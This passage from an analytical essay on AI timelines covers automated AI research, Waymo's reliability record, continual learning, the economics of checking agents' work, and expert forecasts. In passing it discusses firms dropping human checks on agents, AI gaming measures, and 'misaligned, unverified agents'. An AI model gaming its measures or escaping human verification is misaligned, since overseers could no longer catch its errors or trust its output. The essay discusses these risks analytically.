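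Erdil illustrated the diminishing returns with the Duke of Wellington's supposed remark that Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers. Ten Napoleons in the same army, he argued, would not have been worth 400,000. He also thought that a hundred times as many researchers in 2010 could not have deduced which AI designs would work best ten years later, because people found that out by experimenting on much better chips.

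These estimates measure what R&D added to output, so they don't settle whether automating research or automating other work would create more value. A cure for a common disease could be worth far more to people than it adds to GDP. The estimates are also little evidence about which kind of work AI will automate first, because it could start with research even if research accounted for only a small part of AI's eventual value.

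To judge whether AI would automate research before other work, Epoch AI looked at what researchers do. It judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve laboratory work, coordination or special equipment. By the time AI could do all this, it could probably do most routine jobs too. Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, even if it still requires planning long projects and working with colleagues.

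### Why AI research might still come first

AI companies have unusually strong reasons to automate their own research. The work employs relatively few people, at a handful of firms, on very high salaries. If early agents need as much computing power as Erdil expects, firms will use them first where human labor costs most, so his argument about cost works against his prediction about the order of automation. The companies also understand the work, own years of records of how their staff did it, and face little regulation. A failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, so research requires far less consistency than surgery.

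Epoch AI argues that most firms have a limited incentive to automate R&D because others capture most of the benefit. That is less true of a company whose research immediately improves a product it sells and can also use for more research. Governments might also push for automated research in AI, chips and weapons ahead of other work, even if broad automation would do more for growth.

How far automated research could run ahead of the rest of the economy depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. The formula that Cotra used, in which progress depends on the square root of labor times computing power, implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights on labor and computing power, and a fixed amount of computing power, the two values give:

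| Increase in research labor | Speed of progress, elasticity 1 | Speed of progress, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 times |

At 0.7, even an unlimited supply of automated researchers would speed up progress only fivefold until the company got more chips. Epoch AI admits that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. Erdil gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for several months without much growth in computing power.

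Epoch AI also pointed out that researchers had already automated much of their programming without any dramatic acceleration. The best evidence against this so far is METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. The acceleration came before AI had displaced workers on anything like the scale Epoch AI expected to see first. But automating part of research is compatible with the order Epoch AI predicted. In 2024, Erdil had listed software engineering and the abstract parts of AI research among the first work AI would take over.

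Epoch AI's view of which jobs AI will automate first would be in doubt if AI companies no longer needed researchers while most other remote jobs were still beyond AI. In 2026, a forecast from Redwood Research raised the probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, based largely on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If the rest of research depends on judgment that agents still lack, companies could automate nearly all their coding by 2028 and still need people to choose the experiments. Epoch AI could then still be right about the order.

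## Driverless cars, learning on the job and slow adoption

Driverless cars were impressive long before they were reliable. In 1986, a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought the technology was very close, but it took a long time. Partly because of this experience, he expected useful AI agents to take about a decade.

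### Waymo's record

The crash data that Waymo (2025) publishes for its driverless cars begin in September 2020, 34 years after the truck's drive. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They now give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

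Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be three times as high, but it would still be about 85% below the human rate. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

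Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had trouble. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco. Another car separately tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every city. It had already done so in May after similar incidents, but the changes it made then did not fix the problem.

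A low average crash rate therefore didn't make the cars reliable in every situation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. He also warned that Waymo's software keeps changing, so its past miles may be weak evidence of how today's cars perform.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow part of this history a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He argues that each nine takes about the same amount of work, although each removes far fewer failures than the one before. The second nine prevents nine failures in every 100 attempts, and the third prevents fewer than one.

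If the work also proceeds at a steady pace, the failure rate falls exponentially. With *f*₀ as today's failure rate and *n* as the time each nine takes, the failure rate after time *t* is:

*f* = *f*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*n*)

Karpathy recalled getting through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, which works out to 20 to 30 months for each. METR's trend also implies a roughly constant time per nine, because on its logistic curve each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by the same factor. With the slope used earlier and a doubling time of 3.6 months, each nine takes about 14 months.

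This table shows how long an agent that now completes half of 27-hour tasks would take to become more reliable at them:

| Success rate | METR's trend | Three nines in five years | Two nines in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 99% | 28 months | 34 months | 51 months |
| 99.9% | 42 months | 54 months | 81 months |
| 99.99% | 55 months | 74 months | 111 months |

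Karpathy's estimate of a decade is close to the bottom right-hand figure, which is for someone who needs four nines and expects Tesla's slower pace. He didn't calculate it this way, but said that after about 15 years of watching predictions about AI, it "just feels like a decade". He also set a high standard, an agent that a manager would choose over an employee or intern. He thought agents still lacked intelligence and couldn't use a computer well or remember what someone had told them.

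Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it could take half as long if AI doubles the speed of AI research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests it might.

The number of nines also depends on the unit of work. If a failure means a crash with an injury, Waymo has a little over six nines of reliability per mile, about five per ten-mile ride, and about a 50% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. A forecast that agents need "three nines" is therefore incomplete without a unit, such as an action, a task or a month of work.

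### Karpathy's change of view

Karpathy became much more positive about coding agents within two months of the interview. On December 26, 2025, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). In February, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March he had largely stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team.

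Steady improvement can produce a sudden change like this. If an agent's reliability at each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%, assuming each step has the same independent risk of failure. That increase may be enough to make the agent worth using.

But his revision is about programming, and he still sees people as the bottleneck in deciding what to build. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying in a spring 2026 talk that people can outsource their thinking but not their understanding. An agent that writes nearly all of someone's code could still fall short of the employee he described in October.

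### How far driving resembles digital work

An agent can often rewrite a faulty program before anyone uses it, but a driverless car can't undo a crash, and its passenger has no time to check its decisions beforehand. Checking can therefore make up for some of an agent's unreliability. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a test catches nine in ten of its failures, only 1% of its tasks end in an undetected failure. For work that is easy to check, agents may not need to be as reliable as cars did before people can leave them unsupervised.

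Karpathy agrees that mistakes don't matter much in casual programming, but he thinks serious software resembles driving. A security flaw could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and fixing it wouldn't make them private again. Making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file can be just as hard to undo. A company could require human approval for these actions and leave the rest to the agent, but that works only if someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance, which is difficult when a security flaw may look like ordinary code.

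Agents also do so much work that rare errors can happen often. Patel suggested that a coding agent would be much harder to deploy if it had to avoid mistakes for seven years, but then noted that agents could produce seven years' worth of code in far less time. At OpenAI's October rate of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, a company with 300 researchers would use about seven working years of agent time every day, so an error that an employee makes once in seven years would happen daily.

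Patel's best objection to the comparison was that self-driving teams spent much of their time developing basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have to some extent. Moving agents into a new kind of work might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was unsure how much of this ability agents inherit from language models, because the models still had many gaps.

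They agreed that software spreads more easily. A company can run another copy of a model without building another car, and Karpathy considered work with "bits" a million times easier than anything physical. He thought Waymo had so few cars because they didn't yet pay for themselves. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September, but that nearly half of the miles it drives there are without a passenger.

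Waymo also has remote staff who help when a car runs into trouble. Karpathy said that such companies may only have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", but he admitted he didn't know how Waymo's system works. Agents could depend on hidden workers in the same way, so a company's claim that its agents need no supervision means little unless the company also reports how often its staff intervene.

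Even with this help, driverless cars are an example of autonomy arriving well before a large economic effect. Waymo drives about four million miles a week. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in every 15,000.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) argued in a June essay that language models are hard to employ because they lack a different ability, that of improving with practice as people do. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to use them for his podcast, on short tasks such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips to post, and rated them five out of ten. A new editor might have done no better at first, but his editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about his audience and his taste.

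Models can learn a little within a session. When Patel co-wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and improved after he rewrote them, but the model lost what it had learned when the session ended. He could write instructions for the next session, but he compares that to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next a page of notes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

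Learning on the job is a different problem from completing one long task. Suppose an editor prepares 20 one-hour clips a week. A new employee needs correcting on ten of them at first, but that number halves every two months. An AI needs correcting on only five, but never improves. The AI needs fewer corrections for the first two months, but after six months it needs four times as many as the employee. An agent with a 27-hour horizon could easily finish a one-hour clip, but its horizon doesn't measure whether it improves with experience. METR found that newcomers took far longer than maintainers on the same code, which suggests how much accumulated context can help.

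Agents might therefore learn to finish month-long projects alone and still be poor replacements for employees. Reliable autonomy would then arrive before economic AGI, at least for projects where a complete set of instructions is enough. Patel expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, a job he thought would take a manager a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person.

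Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, replied that people and AI differ in degree in how well they learn on the job. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for AI. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving at both. He also thought that frequent confusion, rather than poor learning on the job, was the main limit on agents in most useful tasks in 2025. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job from as few examples as the best people do.

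### Memory and continual learning

AI companies have tried to supply context without changing the model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argued that memory across chats and connections to a person's work files could provide much of what Patel wanted. But the AI has to find the right record and understand why it matters. Patel gave the example of a coding agent that reversed a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

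A more ambitious approach is continual learning, in which the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) keep changing as it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with amnesia, who know a lot but can't form new long-term memories, and argues that a solution may be closer than most people assume. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that experts disagree about how big an obstacle the problem is. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, shares Patel's view that it is a major one, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been more hopeful.

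In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected gradual progress, so no company would suddenly pull far ahead. By August 2026, according to a summary of *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026), he expected that firms would find it hard to switch AI suppliers once a model had learned how they work, and that safety rules could no longer be based on the assumption that training ends before use begins.

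The way companies train their models suggests that AI can't yet learn on the job as people do. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to build practice versions of particular jobs, such as a cross-border company buyout with its own documents, spreadsheets and success criteria. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this would be pointless if models were about to learn like people, because they could pick up such skills at work. Practice jobs might give AI the general skills of many occupations, but they can't teach it what a particular employer wants.

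In late November 2026, Patel still thought the problem was unsolved. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

### How Patel shortened his timeline

Patel has nevertheless shortened his timeline. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

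Patel has changed his mind about how AI will achieve continual learning. In a reply to his 2025 essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* had told him that this was their only serious disagreement. Patel gave continual learning even odds by 2032, while the co-author gave it even odds by the end of 2028, reasoning that automated coding and then automated research would speed up the work. In his new forecast, Patel accepts much of that reasoning. He still thinks today's models learn poorly, but he no longer expects people to have to solve the problem themselves.

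Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which AI has advanced fastest. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes its models better, and it can measure that. Cindy Wu, a researcher who objected to his essay, wrote that most of the difficulty is choosing a measure AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also expects improvements to carry over to other work. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

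A video game is an easier test than a job, though. It gives a score within minutes, whereas Patel's test of learning on the job is how well an AI editor understands his preferences after six months. Automated researchers might find a learning method that does well on games long before anyone knows whether it works in an office.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They place the main delay outside the model and expect people and institutions to control how quickly AI spreads. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through firms and jobs. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is a product, but diffusion requires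 law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can do, because organizations have to change how they operate and regulators have to be convinced that the result is safe. Waymo's freeway ban is an example of the regulatory limit. On this view, capable agents could exist for years before their effect appeared in national output.

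Adoption figures give the argument some support. In the second quarter of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide were using generative AI, according to Microsoft figures reported by 凤凰网. The share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates but only 16.2% across the poorer countries of the "global South". These figures count any use at all, and Karpathy guesses that only about 20 million people use the best models for complex projects.

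Slow adoption delays the effects of economic AGI more than its arrival, but the two delays are hard to separate in practice. If a hospital must spend a year adapting its records and procedures before an agent can work there, the expense of that work is part of the agent's cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's second stage, turning models into useful products, therefore affects both when economic AGI arrives and when people notice it.

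Patel thinks large companies haven't transformed their work with AI because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of it. He rejects the idea that cautious managers are the main obstacle, and a section of his December 2025 essay is titled "Economic diffusion lag is cope". If he is right, some of what looks like slow adoption is a gap in AI's abilities. An agent that learned an employer's habits by itself would remove much of the work of fitting AI into a firm, but an agent that drives cars would still need a regulator's permission to use freeways.

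### AI companies as their own customers

AI companies are a good place to test these explanations because they can adopt their own agents without persuading a customer or waiting for a public release. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Agents there still finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone in October, which slow adoption can hardly explain. At least in AI research, the remaining limit is mostly in the agents or in how well people can instruct them.

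Fast adoption inside AI companies could also lead to the situation Cotra fears, in which AI research speeds up before most people notice. Karpathy estimates that only about 5,000 people have access to the labs' strongest internal systems.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its successors. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any milestone in a lab could suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which is the best evidence so far that recursive self-improvement may have begun.

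Patel and Narayanan could therefore both be right about the next few years. AI might learn to do research, and then to learn on the job, while most employers are still deciding which tasks to hand over. The two forecasters would disagree about what comes next, because Patel expects models that learn at work to pool what every copy has learned. An AI that had worked in a thousand hospitals would need much less preparation for the next one, which would shorten organizational delays but not necessarily legal ones.

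## Economic growth from AI that people still supervise

An employer can profit from AI that makes mistakes, as long as someone can find the mistakes cheaply enough. AI could therefore do most paid work before anyone trusts it to act alone. How much work AI could do under supervision depends mainly on how long the work takes to check and on what happens when the checker misses a mistake.

### Many bounded services instead of one general agent

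Drexler (2019) proposed an early version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get the abilities of a single agent that can do anything from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Earlier discussions of advanced AI had usually imagined the single agent, which would also rewrite itself to get better. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service might need to know a lot of history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

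The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. If a hospital needs a scheduling system and none exists, other services can work out what the staff want, then design, test and upgrade one, so no single system needs every skill. Drexler concluded that "AGI agents offer no compelling value", because they would be harder to build and more dangerous, and would do nothing more that customers need.

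Many of Drexler's services, including self-driving cars, are agents in the ordinary sense. He thought agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals were unnecessary, but acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. He also expected someone to build the riskier kind unless others prevented it. Developers have since made it easier to move from one kind to the other. Drexler expected engineers to assemble broad systems from narrower parts, but a single general model can now do many kinds of work, and its owner can replace a bounded task with an open-ended one by changing the instructions.

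The classic reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern. Tool AIs give advice that people then carry out, and Gwern argues that competition will lead firms to replace them with agents because people are slow. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing them. An agent could therefore outcompete a tool AI even if its decisions were somewhat worse.

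Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next. Gwern thinks regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift from tools to agents but wouldn't remove the pressure to make it.

The argument about speed applies only partly to Drexler's proposal. He distinguishes participation, where people do some of the work, from guidance, where they set goals and judge results, and from monitoring, where they watch for danger. Only participation has to slow the process down. Someone who sets an agent's goals on Monday and reads its results on Friday causes no delay in between. But Drexler was describing basic AI research, and he expected many products that affect the outside world to need more human involvement.

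He also expected each agent to need less human supervision as more copies share what they learn. Suppose a job involves 500 situations that each require ten minutes of human advice the first time they occur. Teaching one agent would take 83 hours. If 1,000 agents share every answer, that comes to five minutes per agent. Sharing saves much less time when the advice concerns one client's tastes or one company's files, since the other agents can't use it.

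### When an unreliable agent pays

Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours. The person can instead give it to an agent, which succeeds with probability *p*, and spend *c* hours checking the result. If the agent has failed, the person does the whole task again. The expected human time is:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Suppose a person can do a task in *H* hours, or check an agent's attempt in *c* hours and redo the task if the attempt failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time with the agent is *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, which is less than *H* when *p* > *c*/*H*. If an eight-hour task takes one hour to check, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. At a 60% success rate, the person spends one hour checking and an average of 3.2 hours redoing failures, so the task takes an average of 4.2 hours instead of eight.

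This table shows how much more a person can produce per hour with the agent than without it:

| Success rate on an eight-hour task | 15-minute check | One-hour check | Four-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 0.9 times |
| 60% | 2.3 times | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 7.6 times | 4.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 24 times | 7.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 32 times | 8 times | 2 times |

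If a person has to check the work, even a perfect agent can multiply output per human hour by at most *H*/*c*, the time the task takes a person divided by the time the check takes. For an eight-hour task with a one-hour check, the limit is eight. This limit matters little when the agent often fails. At a 60% success rate, cutting the check from an hour to 15 minutes raises output by only about a fifth, because the person spends most of their time redoing failures. At 99%, the same cut more than triples output. Once the success rate passes 87.5%, a one-hour check takes more of the person's time on average than redoing failures, so checking limits output more than reliability does.

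OpenAI's agents may have passed the break-even point this year, since the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks they finished alone rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. But the break-even formula doesn't include the cost of running the agent. If running it costs as much as two hours of the person's pay, the agent has to succeed more than 37.5% of the time.

The formula also counts failed work as worthless, which is often too pessimistic. Every submission METR reviewed in its study of open-source projects needed repairs, but the repairs took 42 minutes on average, compared with 78 minutes for the whole job. An agent like that would save time even if it never succeeded, as long as checking its work took less than 36 minutes.

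### When checks miss errors

So far, we have assumed that the checks catch every failure. If they catch only 90%, human time in the example with a 60% success rate falls from 4.2 hours to 3.9, because the person redoes fewer failures. But 4% of tasks then contain an unnoticed error. A firm that measured only hours would think it had become more productive.

The agent still saves 4.1 hours per task, but that saving disappears if each missed error creates more than about 103 hours of extra work. If people doing the whole task themselves would make the same kind of error 2% of the time, the break-even point rises to about 150 hours. If a missed error creates 1,000 hours of extra work and people would never make that error themselves, the checks have to catch just over 99% of failures for the agent to break even.

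Human checking can get worse as agents improve. Gwern points out that people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it. If an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 90% while the share of failures that people catch falls from 90% to 50%, undetected errors rise from 4% of tasks to 5%.

A firm can also stop checking altogether. Let *L* be everything a failure then costs the firm, measured in hours of pay. Compared with perfect checks, leaving the agent alone is cheaper when:

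*L* < *H* + *c*/(1 − *p*)

For the eight-hour task with a one-hour check, a firm whose agent succeeds 90% of the time should stop checking if a failure does less than 18 hours' worth of damage. That threshold rises to 108 hours at a 99% success rate and about 1,000 hours at 99.9%. A firm might therefore stop checking an agent's internal summaries years before it stops checking the payroll.

The firm's calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time, and each failure wastes 80 hours of the firm's time and 200 hours of its customers' time. The firm saves money by not checking, although checking would be better for the firm and its customers combined. Unsupervised use could therefore become common before agents are reliable enough to justify it.

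### An economy limited by verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that human verification, rather than intelligence, will be the binding constraint on growth. Their model compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

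Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show up, from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can often recognize a bad result without waiting that long, but they charge more. If someone with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times the rate, verification costs 50% more.

Firms automate a task when that costs less than a worker's wage, and verify the output when that costs less than their budget for checking. The main result is that growing computing power eventually makes every task cheap enough to automate, while the share that people can afford to verify depends on their experience, their wages and the budget. Suppose people can afford to verify 40% of tasks, spread evenly across the economy. When AI can cheaply do 30% of all tasks, people can verify its work on 12% of all tasks and not on the other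 18%. When AI can cheaply do every task, people can verify its work on 40% and not on the other 60%.

Catalini and colleagues think firms will use AI for many of the unverifiable tasks anyway, because the firms keep the profits and others bear much of the risk. They also expect verification to get harder. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over the routine work of junior staff, fewer of them will become experts. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend on routine work and practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verification at a given wage. As early evidence, they cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experts' corrections also become training data that helps AI take over more of their work.

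Catalini and colleagues say that verification strictly caps the value of AI's work, but their model's production equation contains no such cap. They treat verified work as a share of what agents do, so doubling the number of agents also doubles the amount of verified work, without anyone spending more time checking it. If the equation gives equal weight to measurable work and human oversight, a hundredfold increase in measurable work raises effective labor tenfold, even with no extra oversight. They limit growth in a different way, by assuming that misaligned, unverified agents use up resources in proportion to their number. The *H*/*c* limit is stricter because every additional task needs its own check.

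Their definition of verification also makes the central claim hard to refute. When a check becomes measurable, such as when a program can test code automatically, they reclassify it as execution. Whatever still counts as verification is therefore hard to automate by definition. Progress in automatic checking could remove most of the practical problem without counting as evidence against the theory.

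They allow for AI that checks AI, but assume that this makes hidden errors much worse because both systems share blind spots. In the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, which gives this assumption some support. But how much two systems' errors overlap is an empirical question, and developers could reduce the overlap by using differently trained models or checks that don't involve a language model.

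Slow feedback is also a problem with human work. A venture capital firm can't know for years whether its partners have chosen well, but it employs them anyway because they have track records, reputations and their own money at stake. Agents could build track records too, and an insurer or developer could accept liability for their mistakes. Catalini and colleagues recommend such liability rules and insurance. But the basic model fixes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power in advance, so it can't predict how quickly firms would respond to a shortage of verification.

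### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates how much faster the economy would grow if AI could work without these limits. It compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive but never works alone. In Agent World, agents can replace people in production and research. Each agent does the work of one to ten ordinary workers, and the economy can create more agents by investing in computing power.

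Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain quantities:

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agents therefore add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, or 2.6 at the median. According to the study, this difference compounds to make Agent World's economy three times as large by 2045, though it elsewhere gives figures of 3.6 times and nearly four times.

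The ratio of 3.55 in Sytsma's table of results is higher than the average growth rates would produce. After 20 years, an economy growing at 5.8% a year is about 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2%. A ratio of 3.55 would require a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

Sytsma probably averaged the ratios from all the simulations, so a few with explosive growth raised the average. If nine of ten simulations have a gap of 2.6 points and the other has a gap of 14.6, the average gap is 3.8 points, but the average ratio is about 2.9. The median gap better represents a typical simulation, and it implies that Agent World's economy is about 1.7 times as large.

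In the model, economies where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain little, while those where agents make up more than 90% eventually grow far faster. Sytsma interprets this as a threshold that partial adoption can't reach, but equal increases in the agents' share can require very different numbers of agents. If one agent does as much as one human researcher and the number of human researchers stays fixed, raising the agents' share from 10% to 50% multiplies total research effort by 1.8, while raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies it by five. Much of the apparent threshold may reflect a far larger research workforce.

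Agent World is an upper bound, as Sytsma acknowledges. It assumes that agents are safe, that they substitute perfectly for people and that the economy adjusts without friction. It also leaves out the time people would need to check the agents' work. Some simulations have thousands of agents for every human worker. Even with a thousand agents per worker, a person who spent an entire eight-hour day checking would have less than 30 seconds to review each agent's eight hours of work.

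Tool World greatly underestimates growth from supervised AI, because it assumes AI can raise output only by helping researchers. If accountants used AI to prepare twice as many tax returns, Tool World's output would not directly increase. The 3.8-point gap is therefore between unsupervised agents and AI that helps researchers, and it leaves out most of what supervised agents could do.

### How far supervision can go

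The checking formula gives a rough estimate of the missing case. Suppose supervised AI spreads to half of all working time over 20 years, on tasks like the eight-hour one with a one-hour check, and people spend the time saved on more work, in the same proportions as before. If agents succeed 60% of the time, output per hour across the economy rises by 31%, which adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. If they always succeed and people still check all their work, output per hour rises by 78%, which adds about 2.9 points a year. That increase is slightly larger than the median gap between Sytsma's two worlds.

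These are one-time gains. Once supervised AI has spread as far as it can, growth slows again unless checking gets faster or AI also speeds up research. The half of the work that AI doesn't affect also keeps output per hour from doubling. In Agent World, growth can continue because the economy keeps adding workers.

Supervised AI could reach economic AGI, though not as OpenAI's Charter defines it. This is most plausible for work that takes much longer to do than to check, such as a spreadsheet model whose totals must match known figures.

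Saving labor with supervised AI would be much harder in jobs where checking takes as long as the work. A supervisor who has to listen to every word of an AI tutor's lesson could teach it in the same time, unless one person can oversee several lessons at once. A self-driving car doesn't save labor either if a safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip. In jobs like these, AI has to become reliable before it can save any labor.

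## What panels of forecasters expect, and how they have scored

The forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Patel each depend heavily on one person's view of what AI still lacks. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of people give much later dates for economic AGI, but the people surveyed have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would grow.

### A median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

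The panel's eighth survey, conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked about AGI. Its definition requires a commercially available AI that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The AI must do those tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile did in 2025, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

This definition is stricter than economic AGI on quality, because it covers every office occupation and sets a standard that nine in ten professionals don't meet. It is looser on cost, because few employers would pay five times an employee's wage for similar work.

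The panel estimated when more than half its own members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out a one-in-five chance that the panel won't recognize AGI this century. Multiplying the experts' median answers together gives a 20% chance of recognition by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by about 2057.

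The experts seem to think that AI could change the world without meeting this definition. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians.

The survey also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened:

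| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

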